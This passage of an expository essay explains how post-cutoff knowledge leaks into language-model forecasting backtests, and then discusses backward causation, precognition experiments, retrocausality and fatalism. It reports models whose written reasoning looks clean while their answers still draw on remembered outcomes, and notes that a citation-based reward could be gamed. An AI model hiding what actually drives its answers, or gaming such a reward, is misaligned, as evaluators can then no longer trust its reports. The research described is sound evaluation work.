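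El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions that each had at least one page revealing the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and 0.108 with the worst leaks. The difference shows how much a serious leak can help, but it overstates the average effect on a backtest because all 93 questions had a leak.

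Search engines also rank old pages by what is important now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Removing pages that contain later information can't correct this ranking, because every page in the results may be as old as its date suggests.

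### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An easy alternative is to instruct the model to use only what people knew before a certain date, much as Fischhoff asked his students to disregard the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 questions, telling the models to use nothing later than the start of 2023. Some questions had settled before every model's knowledge cutoff and the others after every cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups.

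They still did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes political outcomes harder to suppress. People forecasting on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the older questions were not much easier.

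Asking the models to reason step by step did not close the gap, and it made the leak harder to see. More than 98% of the written reasoning did not mention anything after the instructed date. The gap was larger for models that developers had trained to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067), although the reasoning models' text mentioned later events slightly less often. A reader who checks the reasoning for later facts can therefore miss leakage that affects only the final number.

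Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past the events, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen in training, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21, so forecasting skill alone does not explain its better score on the 2024 questions.

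Remembered outcomes probably account for much of that difference, but perhaps not all of it. For a question that opened in November 2024, DeepSeek's training data covered October's news, which any forecaster in November could properly have used, and GPT-5.1's did not. Both models were told to ignore everything after 2022, but the experiment had already shown that they don't reliably do so.

### Why before-and-after scores are not enough

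The same difficulty affects the usual check for leakage, which compares a model's scores on questions that settled before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, relative to human crowds, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score. A model's background knowledge goes out of date, so it forecasts events soon after its cutoff better than events a year later.

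For questions from before the cutoff,

observed error = honest error − leakage

where the honest error is what the model would have scored with legitimate information only. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. Its honest score on the earlier questions might have been 0.15, with no leakage and fresher background knowledge. It might equally have been 0.20, with leakage of 0.05, or 0.25 if those questions were harder. Zhang and Stadie prove that collecting more scores cannot decide between these possibilities. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is clean either, because leakage could be hiding a difference in difficulty.

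They also work out how much a partial leak is worth. Let h be the honest forecast and y the outcome, coded 0 or 1. If leakage pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, the new forecast is

p = (1 − w)h + wy

Subtracting y from both sides gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y). The remaining squared error is (1 − w)² times the honest one, so the share that leakage removes is

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

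A leak that moves a forecast halfway to the outcome (w = 0.5) removes 75% of its squared error. For example, a forecast of 40%, made without knowledge of the outcome, has a squared error of 0.36 if the event happened. Moving it halfway to 100% makes it 70%, with an error of 0.09. Even a w of 0.3 removes 51% of the error, so a model's score can be badly misleading when the model recalls the answer only vaguely.

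The formula also implies that leakage matters most when the outcome was a surprise. If a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome gave 90% to an event that happened, its squared error was only 0.01, and perfect recall can't reduce the error by more than that.

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on nearly identical text. One copy read news-style documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the other read the same documents with the outcomes removed. Both gained the same background knowledge, so any difference between them measured leakage. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted a larger gain on the hardest questions, but the documents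 moved the forecasts less on those questions.

### Measuring leakage

Nobody can make a matching clean copy of a commercial model, so Zhang and Stadie propose two substitutes. One is to look for a jump in the model's error at its cutoff date. Background knowledge should go out of date gradually, but memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a jump there is a sign of leakage.

In the experiment with the two copies, this method found a jump of 0.052 in the contaminated model and no significant jump in the clean copy. The true average gain from leakage was 0.024. The jump was larger because most outcomes in the planted documents were "no", so the contaminated model also learned to lean towards "no", which made its later forecasts worse. In ordinary training data, the jump may instead be too small, because people keep writing about an event for months and the data contain little about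 the last few weeks before the cutoff. The method also needs an accurate cutoff date, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that developers provide one.

The other substitute is a second model whose training ended before any of the questions settled. Suppose the model under test scores 0.14 on questions that settled before its training cutoff and 0.21 on later ones, a difference of 0.07. The second model scores 0.18 and 0.22 on the same questions, a difference of 0.04 that can't come from leakage. If the tested model's scores would also have differed by 0.04 without leakage, then leakage accounts for the remaining 0.03, and its adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.17.

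This assumption fails if the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent background knowledge. Its scores then barely change, and the method counts the effect of recency as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the comparison for a newer model, the estimated leakage rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, which they chose because its scores changed over time in a similar way, they found no significant leakage in any of five models.

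That result is only mildly reassuring. The tests could reliably detect leakage only above about 0.05 to 0.10, so they would probably have missed the effect of 16 planted documents per question.

Zhang and Stadie found one probable leak, in GPT-5.5. Older models in the same family had made forecasts in real time, and GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The estimate is based on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies showed a smaller drop that was not significant.

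### Building a clean backtest

Preventing leakage is better than measuring it afterwards, because the measurements are so uncertain. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) saved an average of about 10,100 web pages for each of 1,417 questions first asked in October 2025. Models search only these saved pages, which contain no later edits or new articles. The models must still have training cutoffs before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use later information even with the saved pages.

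A fixed archive also helps with reviewers' hindsight bias. The best single model gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would declare a strike of at least a week, but they didn't declare one. The outcome by itself can't show that 72% was a poor forecast. But Liptay and colleagues' more accurate system gave 30% without access to the outcome, partly because the union usually gave the government several weeks to negotiate after suspending a warning strike. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the single model's worst forecasts, many of them chosen because the better system had done well on them, and found serious errors of judgement in only 24.

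Researchers who need live search can add more filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

- The search engine excludes pages dated after the forecast date.
- A language model reads the remaining pages and removes any that contain later information.
- Tools that fetch data series stop at the forecast date.
- The system blocks the web pages that would show how the question settled.

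Some leaks still get through search filters. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filters and found later facts in 1.37% of them. If leaks were spread evenly and a model read 20 results for each question, about a quarter of the questions would have at least one leak.

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) filter the model's reasoning as well as its sources. They split the reasoning into separate claims, check when each claim first became public, and estimate how much it moved the forecast. On questions that settled after every model's cutoff, a date filter alone left 17–18% of the weight on leaked claims, so these must have come from search results. Discarding those claims and forecasting again from the rest cut this share to about 3–4%.

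Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, instead train models to cite only evidence from before the date in each question. This reduced the share of leaked claims from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Both approaches judge a model by the claims it writes down, but Li and colleagues found that leakage can persist when the writing looks clean. The training method also rewards accurate answers about past events once all the cited evidence is clean, so a model could earn that reward by using a remembered outcome without citing it.

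The most thorough solution is to train a separate model for each year using only text published by then. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a stock-picking test of one such model, ChronoGPT-Instruct. The model's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. At least 54–62% of the ordinary models' apparent skill was therefore genuine, and the share may be higher if they were also better for legitimate reasons. This method gives a trustworthy backtest of the dated model, but it can't show how much a particular commercial model has memorized.

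### How the outcome reaches the answer

In a leaky backtest, the outcome shapes the supposed forecast. An event happens, people write about it, the text enters a training set or a search index, and the model's answer moves towards the outcome. Zhang and Stadie point out that the text need not mention the question. A recession, for example, affects reports about jobs, shops and house prices, and a model can infer the outcome from those reports.

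Every step in leakage runs forward in time. The date in the prompt comes before the event, but the model produces its answer afterwards. Vonich and Hakim added information about later weather to their adjusted starting states in much the same way, but deliberately.

Fischhoff's false endings show that reading about an outcome can raise the probability people give it even if it never happened. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. The British had won the war, so the higher estimate must have come from the sentence the students read.

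A leaked answer depends on what happened, like the eyewitness's report in the bus case, while a forecast stored beforehand does not. When Zhang and Stadie tested GPT-5.5, they could treat the older models' archived forecasts as free of leaked answers without inspecting the reasoning behind them, because ForecastBench had recorded the forecasts before the questions settled.

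## Does a high probability show that the outcome already shapes the present?

Suppose a forecaster with a good record gives a 95% chance of rain tomorrow. Someone might reason like this:

1. A good forecast gives rain a probability of 95%.
2. It will therefore almost certainly rain tomorrow.
3. Tomorrow's rain must therefore already be acting on the present, because otherwise nobody could be so sure of it.

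It is reasonable to expect rain based on the forecast, as long as "almost certainly" means 19 times in 20. But the forecast doesn't show that the rain is already affecting the present. It gives the probability of rain given tonight's evidence, not the cause of that evidence. A later outcome affecting an earlier state, such as a forecast, would be backward influence, which philosophers usually call backward causation and physicists call retrocausality.

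In the invented town, it rains far more often after a forecast of 70% than after one of 10%. Over many days this can't be luck, so something must connect the forecasts with the weather. Present conditions can explain this connection without the rain affecting anything earlier, because they produce both the evidence behind the forecast and, later, the outcome. Low pressure tonight makes the barometer fall, which leads the forecaster to announce 70%, and the same low pressure often brings rain the next day.

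### Common causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this pattern into a general principle in a book that appeared in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains it as follows. If two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, then A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. If C is the common cause, the correlation disappears once C is known:

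P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The same must hold when C is absent, and C must make both A and B more likely. Reichenbach called this C "screening off" A from B.

His own example is a touring theatre company. The leading lady and the leading man usually eat together, and on one night in ten their food is tainted. Each has an 80% chance of falling ill after tainted food and a 10% chance otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 3% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%.

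Someone who hears that the leading lady is ill should raise the probability that the leading man is ill from 17% to 43%. Someone who already knows that the food was tainted should put that probability at 80% whether or not she is ill. Suppose that when both fall ill, he always does so an hour after she does. Her illness still helps to predict his, but his later illness did not cause hers.

The encyclopedia applies the principle to a barometer and a storm. If the pressure drops but a faulty barometer fails to show it, a storm is just as likely as if the barometer were working. Similarly, someone who pushed the needle down by hand could raise the town's rain forecast to 70%, but it would not rain more often.

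A forecast is one step further from the weather than the barometer is. The forecaster works it out from the information set I, so

P(rain | I, forecast) = P(rain | I)

Someone who has all the forecaster's information, and has used it fully, learns nothing more about tomorrow's rain from the forecast, though people who lack some of that information can. This is also true if the forecasting method includes some randomness, such as the small changes made to the starting conditions of each run in a weather ensemble, provided the random numbers have no connection with tomorrow's weather. It would not be true if tomorrow's rain acted directly on the forecast. Among evenings with identical evidence, forecasts would then tend to be higher before wet days than before dry ones.

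Philosophers disagree about whether Reichenbach's principle holds everywhere. Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory in which a chance process makes a useful chemical 80% of the time, and releases a pollutant whenever it makes the chemical. The process causes both but doesn't screen one off from the other, because they occur together 80% of the time, not the 64% (0.8 × 0.8) expected if they were independent given the process. Clark Glymour objects that no such factory exists. The argument about forecasts doesn't depend on who is right, because the way the forecaster calculates the forecast screens it off from the outcome.

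### A likelihood ratio of 1

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of evidence. Let B be the hypothesis that tomorrow's weather influences tonight's forecast. Then

odds of B after the forecast = odds of B before it × P(forecast of 95% | B) / P(forecast of 95% | not B)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a program returns 95% from tonight's readings. It would return 95% from those readings whether or not B is true, so both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio. The forecast is therefore not evidence for or against B, and someone who thought the odds of B were one to a million before hearing it should still think so afterwards.

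A defender of backward influence could reply that the rain acts on the readings, not on the program. If tomorrow's rain lowers tonight's barometer reading, a confident forecast might be more likely under B. But then B has to predict something that ordinary causes don't, such as barometers that fall before rain when the air pressure hasn't dropped. Meteorologists could look for such readings, and finding them would be evidence for B. If tonight's pressure would have produced the same readings anyway, the ratio is still 1.

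A long record of calibrated forecasts doesn't show that the outcome already shapes the present either. Common causes of the forecasts and the outcomes are enough to explain the record, and Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can even achieve calibration without knowing anything about the weather.

### Outcomes that never happen

Of 100 calibrated forecasts that give rain a 95% chance, about five are followed by dry days. In those five cases, the high probability came from the evening's readings and not from later rain, since rain that never falls can't lower a barometer. The forecaster produced the other 95 forecasts in the same way, from the same kind of readings.

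If a forecast is the same whichever outcome follows, the outcome makes no difference to it. For the outcome to have acted on the forecast in the five failures, dry weather would have had to push the forecast of rain up to 95%, just as wet weather supposedly does.

Even forecasts that hardly ever fail are not evidence that the outcome influences the present. Astronomers can predict solar eclipses many years ahead by calculating from the present positions and motions of the Earth and Moon. If something knocked the Moon off course and prevented an eclipse, a table printed this year would still list that eclipse.

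Reichenbach contrasted predictions of this kind with records. Memories, documents, fossils and tree rings hold detailed information about the past because past events helped produce them. People have no comparable source of information about the future. A leaked answer in a backtest is a record, because it comes from text written after the event.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence for backward influence would have to come from forecasts that match outcomes better than all present information allows. Nobody can list everything in the present that might help predict tomorrow's weather, but researchers can study an outcome that nothing in the present helps predict, by choosing it at random after they record the forecast.

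On a common account of causation, A causes B if changing A is a way of changing B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retrocausality in Quantum Mechanics* (2019) uses this account because it doesn't require a cause to come before its effect. To test whether an outcome affects earlier forecasts, an experimenter would therefore control the outcome and see whether those forecasts differ.

Suppose a model gives each of tomorrow's trains a probability of running. After storing the forecasts, the operator tosses a coin for each train and cancels the trains whose coins land heads. If cancellations influence earlier forecasts, the cancelled trains should tend to have had lower probabilities than the others; otherwise, the two groups' probabilities should differ only by chance.

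The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) gives an example in which the magician Houdini predicts coin tosses a minute ahead and is nearly always right. If we compare the hypothesis that he is right 90% of the time with the hypothesis that he is right 50% of the time, each correct prediction multiplies the odds of the first by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). But a high success rate would not prove backward influence until someone had ruled out a trick.

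### The precognition experiments

The psychologist Daryl Bem ran experiments on precognition, which *Feeling the future* (Bem, 2011) defines as awareness of a future event that nobody could have inferred by any known means. This definition excludes ordinary forecasts, however confident, because forecasters infer them from evidence.

In the first of Bem's nine experiments, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, participants were right in 53.07% of 1,560 trials, or 828 times instead of the expected 780. With other pictures, their guesses were no better than chance.

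Attempts to repeat Bem's experiments have mostly failed. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, reran another of them, which tested whether people remember words better if they practise them after the memory test. Their three studies, with 150 participants in total, found no significant effect. *Feeling the future*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists other failures, including a 2021 study of another of Bem's tasks.

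Bem and his supporters had their own evidence in *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016), which combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. The curtain experiment had the largest effect, 0.14 standard deviations across 14 studies and 863 participants. But combining studies doesn't remove their biases. If researchers tend to publish successes, or try several analyses and report the best one, the combined result will also be too high.

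The Transparent Psi Project was designed to prevent this. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) describe how 29 researchers agreed on the method in advance. Of these, 15 accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 rejected it. Ten laboratories then repeated the curtain experiment with 2,115 participants. The software sent every guess straight to a public archive, so nobody could quietly drop disappointing results. Participants were right in 49.89% of 37,836 trials with erotic pictures.

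*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three online studies that repeated the experiment with 26,483 participants in total. In one of the first study's two versions, half of the trials never showed a picture, and the table leaves those trials out.

| Experiment | Trials with erotic pictures | Correct guesses |
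|---|---|---|
| Bem | 1,560 | 53.07% |
| Kekecs and colleagues | 37,836 | 49.89% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 1, standard version | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Study 1, version with some pictures withheld | 37,836 | 50.10% |
| Study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

In study 2, participants did slightly worse than chance, as they had in the standard version of study 1. Chance alone would produce a deviation as large as study 2's only 1.3% of the time. But the larger study 3 found no such effect, and Walleczek and colleagues consider a statistical fluke or an error in the method more plausible than people unconsciously avoiding the pictures. Over all 420,472 trials, participants were right about 49.9% of the time, well within the range that chance would produce.

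Likelihood ratios measure how much more evidence the larger samples provide. The comparison here is between a true success rate of 51%, roughly what later analyses led researchers to expect, and a rate of 50%. Each correct guess multiplies the odds favouring 51% over 50% by 1.02, and each wrong guess multiplies them by 0.98. Bem's 1,560 trials favour 51% by about 5 to 1, while the 37,836 trials of the Transparent Psi Project favour 50% by about 10,000 to 1.

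The project can't exclude a very small effect. In its own simulations, a true rate of 50.2% wrongly led to support for pure chance more than half the time. A positive result would also have been ambiguous, because the computer used a pseudorandom generator, which calculates each choice from numbers already in its memory. Someone who guessed the side correctly might have been responding, by some unknown means, to the computer's present state rather than to the future.

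Bem's participants guessed left or right, and his best result was a success rate of 53%. If that result had held up, it would have been better evidence of backward influence than any number of correct 95% forecasts of rain, because no information available beforehand should have raised the rate above 50%.

### Can an effect come before its cause?

The failed replications show that Bem's method doesn't reliably produce precognition, but not that backward influence is impossible. Many philosophers have thought it impossible because nobody can change the past. Dummett disagrees in *Bringing About the Past* (1964). He imagines hearing that a ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and praying that his son was among them. The objection is that the prayer can't help his son if he drowned, and that he doesn't need it if he survived.

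Dummett points out that people in wartime London used the same argument against air-raid shelters. They said that a bomb would either kill you or not, so taking shelter was either useless or unnecessary. Almost everyone rejects this, because the shelter may be the reason a person survives. Dummett argues that the objection to the prayer has the same flaw. The person praying asks God to have saved the son at the time, not to change what happened.

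He then describes a tribe whose young men travel for two days to a lion hunt, hunt for two days and travel home for two days. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after the fourth. When told that the last two days of dancing are pointless, the chief replies that, in the tribe's experience, whenever a chief stopped after four days, the young men turned out to have been cowards.

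An obvious test is to have the chief dance after observers have returned and reported cowardice. If he dances and the report proves true, his belief is weakened. But the test might keep going wrong. A snake might bite him before he can dance, or he might dance and then discover that the observers had lied. Dummett concludes that the chief can't hold on to all three of these beliefs:

- Dancing makes it more likely that the young men were brave.
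- He can choose freely whether to dance.
- He can find out whether they were brave independently of whether he intends to dance.

Most people would give up one of the first two. Dummett thinks that if experience turned out strangely enough, someone could reasonably give up the third instead, and keep dancing so that the young men will have been brave. He doesn't claim that this ever happens.

Max Black had made a more direct objection in 1956, which philosophers call the bilking argument. After Houdini predicts heads, someone can place the coin tails up, so the toss can't have caused the prediction. One reply is that later tosses might still cause his predictions when nobody interferes. Another is that if the influence is real, every attempt to interfere will fail. The second reply is consistent, but it would be very strange if someone who wanted to turn over a coin never managed to. Nothing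 like this happens with ordinary forecasts, since the train operator can cancel any train after the model has given it a 95% chance of running.

Philosophers still disagree about Dummett's argument. Ben-Yami's *The impossibility of backwards causation* uses ideas from debates about special relativity to argue that Dummett's conditions count against anyone being able to bring about the past. Hasan's *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition* (2018) replies that Ben-Yami and others misread Dummett as defending backward causation only for people who don't know whether the earlier event happened.

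The chief's evidence is a correlation between his dancing, which he freely chooses to do, and the young men's earlier bravery. Neither side appeals to confident predictions. If the chief had instead thought the young men were 95% likely to be brave because they had trained well, his confidence would have given him no reason to dance.

### Influence from the future in quantum physics

Physics provides a more serious reason to consider backward influence. Physicists can prepare two particles together in an entangled state, send them far apart and measure each one. The experimenter at each end chooses a setting for the measuring device, such as the angle of a polarising filter. The correlation between the results seems to violate Reichenbach's principle, because neither measurement appears to cause the other and no ordinary earlier cause screens them off.

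In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that no theory can explain all these correlations if it makes two assumptions. The first is that no influence travels faster than light. The second is that the particles' state before measurement, λ, doesn't depend on the setting that the experimenter later chooses, α:

P(λ | α) = P(λ)

Experiments have confirmed the correlations many times, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. The usual response is to reject the first. The philosopher Huw Price and the physicist Ken Wharton are among those who would rather reject the second and let the choice of setting influence the earlier state of the particles. The influence could then travel back along one particle's path to the source and forward along the other's without exceeding the speed of light.

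Olivier Costa de Beauregard suggested this zigzag in 1947, when he was a student of the physicist Louis de Broglie. De Broglie forbade him to publish the idea and relented only in the early 1950s, after Richard Feynman had begun to describe antiparticles as particles moving backwards in time.

The second assumption can also fail without backward influence. On a view called superdeterminism, events in the distant past determine both the settings that experimenters choose and the state of the particles they measure, as air pressure governs both the barometer and the storm. Causes still come before effects, but the settings are never independent of the particles' state.

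Price also argues from symmetry. The most fundamental known laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, provided that particles are also swapped with antiparticles and left with right. If causal influence at that level is equally symmetrical, some of it should run backwards. In 2012 Price turned this argument into a proof, which assumes among other things that at least part of the quantum state is physically real. Matthew Leifer and Matthew Pusey later showed that a weaker assumption is enough. Theories that avoid backward influence, such as Bohmian mechanics, do so by treating the two directions of time differently in some respect.

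The best-developed retrocausal theory is John Cramer's transactional interpretation, from the 1980s. In this theory, a source sends out a wave, every possible absorber sends a wave back through time, and these waves together determine where the particle goes. Tim Maudlin objects with a thought experiment in which a source is equally likely to send a particle left or right. One detector is close by on the right, and a second is further away on the right but swings round to the left if the first detects nothing in time. The second detector can send a wave back from the left only if the particle has gone left. Whenever that wave exists, the particle should be certain to go left, but the theory gives only a 50% chance.

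In *Is There Really "Retrocausation" in Time-Symmetric Approaches to Quantum Mechanics?*, Kastner (2016) argues more broadly that certain time-symmetric theories describe a static pattern of events in which nothing actively causes anything, in either direction. On her reading, they don't contain backward influence in the sense their supporters intend.

Even if Price and Wharton are right, forecasters couldn't use the influence they propose. Under quantum theory, nobody can send a message through entangled particles, and Walleczek and colleagues point out that this also applies to the theory's retrocausal versions. The later setting would affect a hidden state that nobody can read before the measurement. In a typical experiment, forecasters could therefore still do no better than 50–50 on each single result. The case for retrocausality comes from the correlations between pairs of these unpredictable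 results, and from the symmetry of the laws.

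## If the future is determined or already true, does that change the answer?

Two older ideas seem to connect the future with the present without relying on quantum physics. One is determinism, the view that the laws of nature already fix what will happen. The other is that statements about tomorrow are already true or false today. Either might suggest that a confident forecaster has detected something of the outcome itself.

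### Determinism and probability

According to determinism, the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* quotes the classic statement of this view, by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object, and can calculate how every object will move, so that for it "nothing would be uncertain".

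Forecasters know far less than that. To determine everything that will happen on Earth in the next 24 hours, the state would have to include everything within a light-day, about 26 billion kilometres, because light from anywhere in that region could reach Earth in time to affect what happens.

A probability below 1 is compatible with determinism. Suppose the invented town's weather is deterministic. Its atmosphere has 100 possible states, numbered 1 to 100, and each evening the number goes up by 37, wrapping around from 100 to 1, so the atmosphere goes through every state before repeating one. The barometer falls in states 1 to 40, and the next day is wet after states 1 to 28 and 95 to 100. Anyone who knows tonight's number knows whether it will rain tomorrow. A forecaster who sees only tonight's barometer should still give rain a 70% chance when it is falling (28/40) and 10% when it isn't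 (6/60).

A probability close to 1 doesn't show that the future is determined either. Suppose a box holds 20 radioactive atoms, each with an independent 50% chance of decaying within an hour, and nothing in the present fixes which will decay. The chance that at least one decays is 1 − 0.5²⁰, or about 99.9999%. Physicists who reject determinism explain the reliability of everyday objects similarly, since chance events among huge numbers of particles nearly always average out.

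Observation may not show whether a process is deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an idealised pool table with a rounded obstacle, on which the ball follows Newton's laws exactly. The ball's movement looks random to someone who notes which quarter of the table it is in every 30 seconds, but someone who divides the table into two-centimetre squares and checks ten times a second will see a pattern. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued that for some processes, we could never tell from observations, however many we made, whether a deterministic description or one involving chance is correct, though others dispute his conclusion.

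Physics hasn't settled whether the future is determined either. Even Newton's laws may allow exceptions to determinism. John Norton describes a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. He calculates that the laws allow the ball to stay there forever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction, though critics doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. Many physicists think quantum mechanics refutes determinism, but one version of the theory, Bohmian mechanics, is deterministic.

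### When the future fixes the past

Deterministic laws usually let us work out earlier states from later ones, as well as the reverse. In the town, subtracting 37 from tomorrow evening's number (and adding 100 if necessary) gives tonight's. If tomorrow's number is 57, tonight's must be 20, so the barometer is falling tonight and the forecast is 70%. Tomorrow's complete state therefore fixes tonight's forecast, which may sound like backward influence.

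Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, accepts that under such laws the future determines the past "in exactly the same sense" as the past determines the future. But he adds that "determine" here has a purely logical meaning. One quantity determines another if the second is a function of the first. In this sense, a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit and vice versa, though neither produces the other.

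Tomorrow's rain doesn't determine tonight's forecast, even in this logical sense. Of the 34 states that lead to rain, 28 come with a falling barometer and 6 don't, so someone would need to know tomorrow's whole state, not just that it will rain, to work out whether the forecast was 70% or 10%.

Russell wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause" because advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy use equations and don't need causes. If he is right, neither tonight's air pressure nor tomorrow's rain causes tonight's forecast.

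Most people would rather keep the idea of causation and explain why causes come before their effects. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, starts from statements about what would have happened if things had been different. If he were typing different words today, there would be different words on the page tomorrow, but there is nothing clearly true to say about how yesterday would have been different. Later events depend on earlier ones in this way, but ordinarily not the reverse. Lewis thinks causation consists of chains of such dependence, so a later event could cause an earlier one only if the earlier one depended on it. He assumes determinism for the sake of argument, so the difference between past and future can't come from the future being undetermined.

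People sometimes reason in the other direction. In one of Lewis's examples, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis calls this back-tracking. He allows it in some conversations but excludes it from his account of causation.

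Back-tracking, or reasoning from an outcome to its likely causes, can make a forecast seem to depend on its outcome. Suppose it rained today after a forecast of 70%. On the ordinary reading of "if it had stayed dry", last night's pressure and forecast are unchanged, and the rain doesn't come. Someone who back-tracks might reasonably infer instead that the pressure would probably have been higher last night, and that the forecaster would have seen this and given a lower probability.

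Lewis also tried to explain why the ordinary reading keeps the past as it was, even though the laws work equally well in both directions of time. Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* illustrates Lewis's answer with Gretta, who cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. To find out what would have happened if she hadn't, Lewis considers the histories in which she doesn't crack the egg and picks the one most like the actual history. If that history obeyed deterministic laws without exception, it would have to differ from the actual one at every moment, however far back. But a tiny violation of the laws just before 8:00, such as a few extra neurons firing in Gretta's brain, could stop her while leaving everything earlier unchanged.

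The alternative is to keep everything after, say, 8:05 the same and change the past. Lewis thought this would take an enormous miracle, because something would have to create the bits of egg in the pan, Gretta's memory of cracking it and every other trace. On his view, the most similar history therefore has the same past as the actual one and a different future.

Elga replies that a small miracle is enough. If the actual process is run backwards from 8:05, vibrations converge on the pan and throw the egg back into its shell, which requires very precise coordination. Moving a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 would spoil that coordination. In the resulting past, the egg was in the pan all along and Gretta never cracked it, but everything after 8:05 is the same, including her false memory of cracking it. If Elga is right, Lewis's explanation fails for many ordinary processes in which disorder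 increases. The difference Lewis wanted to explain remains, since Elga also accepts that we normally take later events to depend on earlier ones.

Under the town's rule, tomorrow's state determines tonight's whether the forecast is 70%, 10%, or never made. If rain instead followed a falling barometer by pure chance seven times in ten, the forecast would still be 70%, but tomorrow's state might no longer determine tonight's.

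### The sea battle

Fatalists argue that whatever happens has to happen, and their best-known argument doesn't mention laws of nature. It goes back to chapter 9 of Aristotle's *On Interpretation*, which discusses whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow. A simple version runs as follows:

1. Either it is true now that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, or it is true now that there won't.
2. If it is true now that there will be a battle, there must be one.
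3. If it is true now that there won't be a battle, there can't be one.
4. Therefore, whatever happens tomorrow happens necessarily.

The second step is ambiguous. With B for "there will be a battle" and □ for "necessarily", it could mean either of two things:

□(B → B): necessarily, if there will be a battle, there will be a battle.

B → □B: if there will be a battle, there will necessarily be a battle.

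The first is trivially true, but the argument requires the second. Inferring the second from the first is known as the modal fallacy. Necessarily, the ticket that wins a lottery is the winning ticket, but it doesn't follow that this ticket had to win. Russell accepts that the future is determined in the sense that it "will be what it will be", but he treats this as a matter of logic that applies equally to the past and doesn't force anything to happen.

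### The Master Argument

Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician of the generation after Aristotle, had an argument that avoids this slide. He relied on the idea that nobody can now do anything about the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, his Master Argument was that these three statements can't all be true:

- Every true statement about the past is necessary.
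- Nothing impossible follows from something possible.
- Something is possible that neither is true nor ever will be.

Something is "necessary" here if nobody can prevent it any longer, so things can become necessary with time. Diodorus accepted the first two statements, rejected the third, and concluded that only what is or will be true is possible. Historians know little about how he reached this view, but he may have reasoned roughly as follows.

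Suppose there will be no sea battle tomorrow. Then it was already true yesterday that there would be no battle two days later. That is a truth about the past, so by the first statement it is now necessary. If there were a battle tomorrow, what was true yesterday would have been false, which is now impossible. By the second statement, nothing possible can have an impossible consequence, so the battle is impossible. By the same reasoning, if there will be a battle, nobody can prevent it.

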